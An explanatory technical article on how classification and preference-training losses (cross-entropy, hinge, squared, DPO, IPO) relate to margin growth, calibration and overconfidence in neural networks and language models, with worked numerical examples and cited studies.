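# Bounded-target losses, margin maximisation and overconfidence in trained models

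## Background: scores, probabilities, calibration and preference training

A machine-learning model learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the training data. Some losses are smallest at a finite score. For example, a squared loss with a target of 1 is smallest when the score is exactly 1, and it penalises a score of 2 as much as a score of 0. Other losses keep falling as the right answer's score moves further above the wrong one's, and if every training label agrees, no finite lead minimises them. Developers must therefore choose whether training specifies how far a model's scores should move or only in which direction. They commonly train chatbots on human preferences with losses of the second kind, which critics suspect of leaving models too sure of their answers and too uniform in what they write. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning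 from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued that in one popular method, the term meant to keep a model near its starting point becomes ineffective when the preference data are unanimous.

### From scores to probabilities

Take a model that must choose between two answers, Paris and Lyon, to a question about the capital of France. It computes a raw score for each, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. Suppose the logits are 2 for Paris and 0 for Lyon. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum:

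probability of Paris = exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88

Logits of 102 and 100 would give the same 88%, because the probability depends only on the difference between them. That difference, the right answer's score minus its rival's, is the margin. With two options, the softmax gives the right answer a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)), which is the logistic function, written σ(margin).

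Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. For the two-option question, the loss is as follows.

| Margin | Probability of the right answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The table assumes that the label is always Paris. If the question were contested and 80 out of 100 labels favoured one answer, the average loss would be smallest at a probability of 80%, a margin of about 1.39, and would rise on either side. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the general result that, in expectation, cross-entropy is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Label smoothing, which trains towards a softened label such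 as 90% instead of 100%, relies on the same property. Cross-entropy therefore does not inherently favour exaggerated probabilities. If training does produce them, the cause is training sets that pair each question with one label and no sign of doubt.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top answer. Calibration is how closely that probability matches how often the answer is right. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires the same match at every level of confidence. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident in the opposite case.

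No finite set of answers can test every possible confidence level, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages within each bin. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all at 95% confidence, and 80 are right. Every answer falls in one bin, so the ECE is |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15. If the model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 75 are right, average confidence and accuracy over the 200 answers are both 77.5%. The ECE is still 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.15, because it uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so underconfidence in one bin does not cancel overconfidence in the other.

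A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that assigns 25% to each option of every four-option question. It is right a quarter of the time, so its ECE is zero. ECE also depends somewhat on the number of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15, while Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use 10 by default. Kim and Kang also measure ranking, the probability that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, which ECE does not capture.

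Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after training by dividing all its logits by one positive number, the temperature. Developers choose the temperature that minimises cross-entropy on labelled examples kept out of training. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The top answer stays the same because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the logits.

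With two options, a confidence of 95% corresponds to a margin of 2.94 and a confidence of 80% to a margin of 1.39, so a temperature of about 2.12 would correct the confidence of the first batch of answers above. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the best temperature is unique as long as the model gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets them all right, cross-entropy keeps falling as the temperature shrinks towards zero, and the fit pushes every confidence towards 100%. This is the same open-ended behaviour of the loss as before, but with only the temperature being trained. Users of language models apply the same operation when they adjust the sampling temperature by hand, but they do so to make text more or less random, without using labelled data or trying to calibrate the model.

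### How developers train a language model on preferences

A large language model applies these methods to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and takes the softmax. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy on the actual next token over a very large body of text. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. For a response of several paragraphs, this sum is a large negative number.

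Pretraining produces a base model, which often only continues the text it is given. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT established the classic recipe for turning a base model into an assistant.

The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example answers to prompts and minimise the same next-token cross-entropy on them, counting only the answer tokens. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

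An example answer shows one acceptable response, with nothing to say how much better it is than another. For that, developers use preference pairs: annotators read two responses to one prompt and mark the one they prefer. A reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, then learns to score responses so that the scores predict the annotators' choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. For responses A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B),

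probability that annotators prefer A = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

This is the two-option softmax with rewards in place of logits and the difference in reward as the margin. If A has a reward of 3 and B has a reward of 1, the predicted probability that annotators choose A is 88%, and it is the same for rewards of 103 and 101. The training loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), and the table above gives its values. The formula assumes that all the choices reflect a single scale of quality, so no set of rewards can fit annotators who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

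Reinforcement learning puts the reward model to use. The language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The objective is to maximise

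average reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(trained probability / reference probability) over responses that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of moving: a large β keeps the model close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, name two purposes for the penalty. It keeps the model on the kind of text where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers.

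This objective has an exact solution. The quantity to maximise is the average of r − β log(trained / reference). Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(trained / (reference × exp(r/β))). If the product in the inner brackets summed to 1 over all responses, this average would itself be a KL divergence, which is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. Dividing the product by its own sum, Z, makes it a proper distribution and changes the objective only by a constant. So for each response y to a given prompt, the optimum is

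new(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The new probability is proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose the reference model gives 20% to a good response and 80% to a poor one, with rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the weights are 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the good response rises to 65%. At β = 0.1, the good response's multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, and its probability reaches 99.98%. A finite difference in reward therefore produces a finite shift in probability, but the shift can be extreme.

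Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this formula. It dispenses with the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(y) = β log(new(y) / ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is impractical to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so Z cancels:

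r(preferred) − r(rejected) = β × [log(new(preferred) / ref(preferred)) − log(new(rejected) / ref(rejected))]

The expression in square brackets is the log-ratio gap: how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives

DPO loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio gap)

Developers can minimise this loss directly on a fixed set of preference pairs. At the start, the trained model equals the reference, the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 3 and lowers that of the rejected one by 2, the gap is 5, and with β = 0.1 the loss drops to 0.47. The loss also drops to 0.47 if the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 2 and that of the rejected one falls by 7. Lambert warns in *Lecture 6*, from a course that accompanies the textbook,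 that the loss can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely, because it depends only on the gap.

The DPO loss is also based on the logistic function. Azar and colleagues point out that when annotators always choose the same response, the Bradley-Terry formula can give that response a probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses a squared loss to pull the log-ratio gap towards a fixed finite value.

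Current training pipelines are longer than the 2022 recipe. Many add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lambert also describes 2026 recipes in which developers train several specialist models, each with heavy reinforcement learning in one domain, and then distil their skills into a single model. Because a finished chatbot has usually been trained with several losses, it is hard to attribute a habit of the chatbot to any one of them.

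### Three meanings of "confidence"

Confidence has one obvious meaning for an image classifier, but researchers use the word for at least three quantities in language models, and these may not match.

Token probability is the confidence measure closest to the training loss. On multiple-choice questions, Xiao and colleagues take the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and rescale them to sum to 1. If a model puts 60% on A, 20% on the other three letters together and the rest on other tokens, its confidence in A is 75%. Longer answers require a rule for combining tokens. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), which presents a method for spreading stated confidence over several candidate answers, describes the conventional rule, which is to multiply the token probabilities. Kim and Kang use the geometric mean, which does not shrink merely because an answer is long.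 For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean 0.71, so the same answer can look doubtful or fairly secure depending on the rule. Every token probability also depends on the text before it. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence in that answer.

Token probability splits one meaning across many wordings. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings, and each may have a modest probability even if the model almost never names another city. Measuring how often an answer appears across repeated samples, whatever its wording, avoids this problem. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many responses to one question at temperature 1, use another language model to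 reduce each to a short answer, and group the answers by meaning. The share of responses in the largest group is the semantic confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, the most common answer is right 70% of the time among questions with 70% semantic confidence.

Verbalised confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks it to estimate its confidence. The prompt may ask for a number between 0 and 1 next to the answer, or for a phrase from a fixed list. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a list that runs from "No chance", for probabilities up to 0.1, to "Almost certain", for those above 0.9. A stated 90% is a string of tokens, which a model can produce with a probability of 99% or of 30%. Losses such as DPO act on the probabilities of responses, so they directly change token probabilities and, with them, sample frequencies.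 Their effect on stated confidence is indirect and depends on whether the preferred responses in the training data are worded confidently.

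## Which losses have a finite target

The Paris and Lyon question can be reduced to a single score s, the logit for Paris minus the logit for Lyon. The label y is +1 when Paris is right and −1 when Lyon is. The margin is m = y × s, and most standard classification losses are functions φ(m) of the margin alone.

A loss φ is a bounded-target loss if some finite margin m* satisfies φ(m*) ≤ φ(m) for every m. It is an unbounded-target loss if it keeps falling towards a limit as m grows but never reaches it. For convex losses, whose slope never decreases as m grows, Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, use an equivalent test, which is whether t₀ is finite. They define t₀ as the smallest margin at which the loss stops falling, or infinity if there is no such margin.

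| Loss | φ(m) | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.018 | no finite margin |
| Exponential | exp(−m) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.018 | no finite margin |
| Hinge | max(1 − m, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | every m ≥ 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(1 − m, 0)² | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | every m ≥ 1 |
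| Squared | (1 − m)² | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | m = 1 only |

Logistic loss is cross-entropy with two options. Its slope at margin m is −1/(1 + exp(m)), which is −0.018 at a margin of 4 and −0.0003 at a margin of 8. Gradient-based training changes scores in proportion to this slope, so the updates that widen the margin shrink as it grows but never reach zero.

Hinge loss and truncated quadratic loss have zero slope beyond a margin of 1, so their target is a minimum margin. If training pushes an example to a margin of 50, perhaps as a side effect of fixing another example, neither loss brings it back. Squared loss does, because its slope is positive beyond the target. At a margin of 2 the slope is +2, so training lowers the score of an answer that was already right. The value 1 is a convention in all three losses, and a developer could as easily choose 0.1 or 30.

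The same loss functions also appear in preference training. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) matches DPO to logistic loss, IPO to squared loss and a method called SLiC to hinge loss.

### Properties that resemble a finite target

A loss can have a bounded value and still have no finite target. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos derived the Savage loss, 1/(1 + exp(2m))², in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* and named it after the statistician Leonard Savage. It always lies between 0 and 1, so a mislabelled example with a margin of −50 has a loss of at most 1, whereas its exponential loss would be exp(50). This makes the Savage loss less sensitive to outliers. In tests on ten small datasets with added outliers, a boosting algorithm based on it (boosting combines many simple classifiers into one) generally had lower error than two older algorithms,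 AdaBoost and RealBoost. For correct answers, however, the Savage loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as the logistic loss does. It is 0.014 at a margin of 1 and 0.0003 at a margin of 2. The later Tangent loss does limit the margin for correct answers. Masnadi-Shirazi (2010) argued in *On the Design of Robust Classifiers for Computer Vision* that robustness requires a penalty on large positive margins as well as large negative ones.

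Gradient clipping caps the size of each update. This changes how fast the scores move but does not move the minimum of the loss. With a cap of 1 on the slope, clipping would not affect logistic loss, since its slope is never steeper than −1.

Some methods subtract a constant γ from the margin inside the logistic loss, which gives log(1 + exp(−(m − γ))). This shifts the loss curve to the right by γ but does not make γ a finite target. With γ = 2, the loss is 0.69 at a margin of 2 and keeps falling as the margin grows.

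Weight decay is the technique most similar to a loss with a finite target. It adds a penalty on the size of the model's weights, and logistic loss plus this penalty reaches its minimum at finite weights. But this is the minimum of the total over all training examples, so it sets no target for any one of them. For example, take a model with a single weight w that scores an input x as w × x, and two training examples, x = 1 and x = 3, both labelled +1. The sum of their logistic losses plus 0.01 × w² is smallest at w ≈ 2.83, which gives margins of 2.8 and 8.5, corresponding to probabilities of 94% and 99.98%.

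Penalising the scores themselves gives each example its own target margin, as Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) explain in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*. If each example's loss is 0.99 times the logistic loss plus 0.01 times the squared score, the target is a margin of about 2.81. The total loss is still a sum of separate terms, one per example, whereas with weight decay the examples interact through the shared weight penalty. A model may not be able to reach the target on every example. The one-weight model cannot give both inputs a margin of 2.81, and the best compromise, w ≈ 1.32, gives them margins of 1.3 and 4.0. Beck and colleagues find that, in general, the scores cluster as tightly around the target as the model and data allow.

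### What "margin maximisation" means for a support vector machine

The support vector machine (SVM), a classifier widely used before deep learning, maximises the margin and uses hinge loss, which has a finite target. These are compatible because "margin" has a second meaning here, the distance between the decision boundary and the closest training example. This distance equals the smallest m divided by the length (norm) of the weight vector, so doubling all the weights doubles every m but leaves the distance unchanged.

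Suppose one example with the label +1 is at x = 2, one with the label −1 is at x = −2, and the score is again w × x. For any positive w, the boundary is at 0, a distance of 2 from each example. Hinge loss with a very small weight penalty gives w = 0.5, where both values of m are 1. With logistic loss and the same kind of penalty, w grows without limit as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

Rosset, Zhu and Hastie prove in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that this agreement on the boundary is general. If some boundary separates the training examples perfectly and the weight penalty shrinks to zero, then hinge, truncated quadratic, logistic and exponential loss all converge to a boundary that maximises the distance to the nearest examples. Their condition is that the ratio of the loss at a slightly smaller margin to the loss at a slightly larger one grows without limit as the margin approaches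 some value T. T is 1 for hinge loss and infinite for logistic and exponential loss.

Exponential loss and hinge loss with a weight penalty both select the same direction for the weights, but only hinge loss also fixes their length. Suppose two classifiers have weight vectors of length 1 and smallest margins of 0.5 and 0.4. If both vectors grow to length 100, these margins become 50 and 40, and the exponential losses of the closest examples are exp(−50) and exp(−40). The first loss is about 22,000 times smaller, and at a large enough scale the classifier with the larger margin always has the lower total loss. Under hinge loss, the first classifier needs a length of 2 to reach a margin of 1 and the second needs 2.5, so the weight penalty favours the first.

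Squared loss isn't on the list, because Rosset and colleagues show that polynomial losses need not lead to the maximum-distance boundary. The logit penalty that Beck and colleagues study also changes the boundary. For Gaussian (bell-curve) data, they prove that the penalty aligns the weights with Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction that best separates the class averages relative to the spread within each class. In their simulations with heavier-tailed data, the direction of the weights shifted abruptly when they introduced the penalty, then stayed nearly constant as they strengthened it, while the length of the weight vector kept changing. The accuracy of a linear classifier like theirs depends only on the direction, so moving the target mainly changes the model's confidence.

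### The best score when labels disagree

The definition of a finite target supposes that every label agrees. Now let the label for one input be +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. The average loss for a score s is

p × φ(s) + (1 − p) × φ(−s)

For logistic loss, the slope of this average simplifies to σ(s) − p. It is zero when σ(s) = p, so the best score is

s = log(p / (1 − p))

For squared loss, the average is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)(1 + s)², with slope 2s + 2 − 4p. Setting that to zero gives

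s = 2p − 1

For hinge loss, the average loss between s = −1 and s = 1 is a straight line, 1 + (1 − 2p)s. If p is above 0.5, the line falls until s = 1. Beyond 1, the majority label adds no loss and the minority label's loss keeps rising, so the average rises. At p = 0.8, the average loss is 0.64 at a score of 0.6, 0.4 at a score of 1 and 0.6 at a score of 2. The best score is therefore 1 whenever 0.5 < p < 1, and −1 whenever 0 < p < 0.5. At p = 0.5, any score from −1 to 1 is equally good.

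| p | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 or more |

The logistic target is therefore finite unless all the labels for an input agree, which often happens even for contested questions. Suppose 80% of potential annotators would choose answer A, the rest would choose B, and a developer asks three of them. All three choose A with probability 0.8³ ≈ 51% and all three choose B with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%, so about 52% of such questions enter the training set with unanimous labels. The share is 100% if the developer asks only one annotator per question.

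Even when all the labels for each input agree, the best score can still be finite if the model is not flexible enough to fit all the labels at once. If similar inputs have different labels and the model cannot tell them apart, they act like conflicting labels for one input, and the best score stays finite. For linear classifiers, this depends on whether some boundary separates the training examples perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if one does, logistic loss has no finite minimiser and only the direction of the weights settles, whereas linear regression under squared loss has finite solutions. Rosset and colleagues regard perfect separation as a mild assumption when a model has very many features.

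This defence of logistic loss does not extend to every unbounded-target loss. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) work through the sigmoid loss in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. In its simplest form, this loss is 1 − tanh(m), which lies between 0 and 2. At p = 0.8 its average is 1 − 0.6 × tanh(s), which falls towards 0.4 as s grows but never reaches it, so the target is infinite even when 20% of the labels are contrary. Adding a constant margin γ inside the logistic loss also distorts the target. With γ = 2 and p = 0.8, the best score rises from 1.386 to about 3.11, which the softmax turns into a probability of 96% rather than 80%.

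### Hinge loss and lost probabilities

A score of 1 minimises the expected hinge loss both for an input whose label is positive 60% of the time and for one whose label is positive 99% of the time. Because both inputs get the same score, no later correction can recover the difference from it. Bartlett and Tewari state that, as an SVM's training data grows without limit, its scores cannot identify the probability of a label within any interval. With truncated quadratic loss, the probability can be recovered across the whole range, because the best score is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of a positive label. Both losses have a finite target of 1, so having a finite target does not explain this difference.

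In exchange, hinge loss produces an SVM that is faster to run because it has fewer support vectors, the training examples on which the final SVM depends. If every input has p = 0.8, about 40% of the examples are support vectors under hinge loss in the limit of large data, compared with all of them under truncated quadratic loss. At p = 0.99, the proportion falls to 2% under hinge loss but remains 100% under truncated quadratic loss. Bartlett and Tewari prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable for convex losses. They also show that a loss with an infinite t₀, such as the exponential, keeps all its examples in the limit.

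They also construct intermediate losses, such as one third of the truncated quadratic loss plus two thirds of the hinge loss. Between scores of −1 and 1, the average of this loss is lowest at s = 4p − 2, so a best score of 0.4 identifies a probability of 60%. But the best score reaches 1 at p = 0.75 and stays there, so 80% and 99% are again indistinguishable. At p = 0.8, the mixture turns about 80% of examples into support vectors. It therefore falls between its two component losses both in how many support vectors it produces and in how much information it preserves about probabilities.

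Hinge loss is nevertheless "classification-calibrated", as Bartlett and colleagues define the term. A loss has this property if, for every p other than one half, forcing the score to have the wrong sign raises the lowest achievable average loss. A convex loss has it exactly when its slope at m = 0 is well defined and negative, which is true of all five losses in the first table. The property ensures that the model can learn which label is more likely. Despite its name, it doesn't concern calibration in the usual sense.

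### Proper losses and the reading of scores

Properness is the property that does concern probabilities. When a model predicts probability v for an event whose true probability is p, a loss is proper if its average is lowest at v = p, and strictly proper if it is lowest only there. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives squared error and cross-entropy as the familiar examples.

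Properness applies to probabilities and a finite target applies to scores, so connecting them requires a formula that converts a score into a probability, which statisticians call a link. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos obtain the link by inverting the best-score formula. The link is σ(s) for logistic loss and (s + 1)/2 for squared loss, while hinge loss has none.

The derivation of the Savage loss shows that the choice of link alone can decide whether the target is finite. Squared error on the probability v of the right label is (1 − v)². With the link v = (m + 1)/2, this becomes (1 − m)²/4, which is the ordinary squared loss apart from a constant factor and has its minimum at m = 1. With the link v = σ(2m), it becomes the Savage loss, 1/(1 + exp(2m))², which has no finite minimum. Both versions lead to a stated probability of 80% if 80% of labels agree. If all labels agree, both lead to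 100%, which corresponds to a score of 1 under the first link and an infinite score under the second.

With three unanimous annotators, squared loss with its own link leads to as much overconfidence as logistic loss. Its target is finite, but the predicted probability is still 100%, when the true figure is 80%. The finite target does limit the size of the scores, which affects confidence if developers convert them into probabilities with a different formula, such as a softmax.

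A proper loss also does not guarantee calibration when the model is too simple. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes. Inputs from class 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs from class 1 between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, so it is badly miscalibrated even though it minimises cross-entropy. A model that always predicts 50% would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

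For any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its predicted probabilities can lower its expected loss. Temperature scaling is one such function, so if some temperature other than 1 lowers a model's expected cross-entropy on new data, the model was not perfectly calibrated. This condition applies whether or not the loss has a finite target.

Experiments with image and text classifiers confirm that it matters how developers read the scores. Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, trained networks with a squared loss that pulls the right class's logit to 1 and every other logit to 0, then converted the logits to probabilities with a softmax. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, accuracy was 97.7% and the ECE was 75 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for cross-entropy. The network was severely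 underconfident because the softmax is the wrong link for that loss. A network that hit its targets exactly would have a softmax confidence of e/(e + 9), or 23%, which is about 75 points below the measured accuracy and explains most of the ECE.

The size of the target matters just as much. For CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Hui and colleagues also used a version of the loss with a target of 10 for the right class. Hitting that target exactly would give a softmax confidence of 99.6%, whereas hitting a target of 1 would give under 3%. With the larger target, the ECE was 12.7 points, somewhat better than the 17.9 for cross-entropy.

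Squentropy, the best-calibrated loss in their comparison, has no finite target. It adds the average squared logit of the wrong classes to cross-entropy. This term pulls those logits towards 0 but lets the right class's logit grow without limit. Squentropy had a lower ECE than both cross-entropy and squared loss in 26 of 32 tasks.

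## How training without a finite target produces overconfidence

Cross-entropy has no finite target when all the labels for an example agree. This leads to overconfidence only when the model is flexible enough to classify every training example correctly but still makes mistakes on new examples. Once no training errors remain, cross-entropy can fall only if the margins widen, and the simplest way to widen them is to scale up all the scores. Confidence then climbs towards 100%, whatever the accuracy on new examples.

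### How fast the scores grow

Take a single training example whose margin m starts at 0. Gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes m at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss. For logistic loss this gives

dm/dt = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp(m) and integrating gives

m + exp(m) = t + 1

The left-hand side grows linearly with time, and once m is large, exp(m) accounts for nearly all of it, so m is close to log t. The margin is 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. Under squared loss with a target of 1, the same calculation gives m = 1 − exp(−2t), which is within 0.0001 of the target by t = 5 and remains so.

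Now suppose a model has many training examples, all with this margin, and its scores on new examples are just as large but have the wrong sign 10% of the time. Its test accuracy is 90% throughout.

| Time t | Margin | Confidence | Training cross-entropy | Test cross-entropy | Test ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 89.8% | 0.107 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99.0% | 0.010 | 0.47 | 9.0 |
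| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.69 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 99.9999% | 0.000001 | 1.38 | 10.0 |

The model passes the correct confidence at about t = 10 and is overconfident from then on. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) notes that if a network has more parameters than training examples and cross-entropy training continues for ever, its test ECE tends to its test error, which is 10% here.

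### Gradient descent and the maximum margin

Real models have many weights, and their training examples differ in difficulty, so training also changes where the decision boundary lies. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to a linear classifier when some boundary separates the training examples perfectly. With logistic loss and a small enough step size, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

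w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the SVM's solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The length of w(t) therefore grows without limit, while its direction approaches that of ŵ, which defines the separating boundary furthest from the nearest training examples. Rosset and colleagues had reached the same boundary by adding a weight penalty and shrinking it to zero, but gradient descent finds it without a penalty.

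The examples with the smallest margins largely determine the direction of the weights, because each example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to exp(−margin). If two examples have margins of 5 and 10, the one with the smaller margin contributes about 150 times as much. After the weights double in length, the margins are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000.

The direction of the weight vector converges much more slowly than the loss. After t training steps, its distance from the final direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 divides the loss by about 1,000 but only halves the remaining error in direction, so accuracy on new examples can improve long after the training loss has become tiny. Soudry and colleagues observed this when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten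 classes.

| Epoch | Length of weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes as training went on, but its average loss per mistake rose, from about 4 to about 13 if nearly all of the validation loss came from mistakes. Soudry and colleagues advise developers to judge progress by validation error rather than validation loss, because the loss can rise without the classifications getting worse. For anyone who relies on the predicted probabilities, though, the higher loss means the network has become worse.

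The theorem covers linear classifiers and a few restricted cases of deep networks. The essay *Position* (2026) describes how Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. They also found that margins kept growing relative to the size of the weights on MNIST and CIFAR images. The direction of the weights depends on the training algorithm. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, the optimiser Adam separated the data but did not approach the maximum-margin boundary. The growth in the weights' length matters more for confidence than their exact direction.

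### Overconfident image classifiers

The classic evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who in 2017 compared LeNet, a five-layer network design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, against LeNet's 4.9%. When they varied one design choice at a time, ECE rose as they made a network deeper or wider. It fell as they increased weight decay, and kept falling well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting in cross-entropy.

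Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE to 1.3%. This supports the explanation that growing scores cause overconfidence, since a single divisor can correct scores that are all too large by a similar factor. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors were nearly equal. However, they wrote that they "cannot claim causality". Batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network, also worsened calibration, and they could not explain exactly why.

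The mechanism also requires a gap between training and test performance. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* reports that networks are often well calibrated on their training examples throughout training, and that calibration worsens on test data by at most about as much as accuracy does. This fits two exceptions in Guo and colleagues' results, a dataset of house numbers with 2% test error and one of news articles with 3%, where ECE was below 1%. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) found that on CIFAR-10 the optimiser Muon produced very large training margins and a training ECE near zero, while the test ECE remained high.

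In later architectures, high accuracy no longer went with poor calibration. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use convolutions, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues point out that these networks also usually minimise cross-entropy, so the loss alone cannot determine how overconfident a classifier becomes.

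Minderer and colleagues also varied pretraining within one family of ResNets. Longer pretraining made the models more accurate but worse calibrated, as would happen if their scores kept growing. Pretraining on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million had no consistent effect, and after temperature scaling one model's ECE was 1.85% in both cases. This is only weak evidence that the amount of data doesn't matter, because temperature scaling corrects scores that are all too large by the same factor, and all the models had the same final fine-tuning on ImageNet. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most.

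### Squared loss against cross-entropy

A more direct test is to train the same network with a bounded-target loss. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, did this on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision. They kept the settings that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, except for the learning rate and, in tasks with many classes, the scaling of the loss. Squared loss matched or beat cross-entropy in accuracy on 22 tasks. On one speech dataset, it reduced the word error rate from 10.6% to 9.8%. Cross-entropy had a clear advantage on only one vision architecture. Networks trained towards a finite target therefore lose little accuracy, but Hui and Belkin did not measure calibration.

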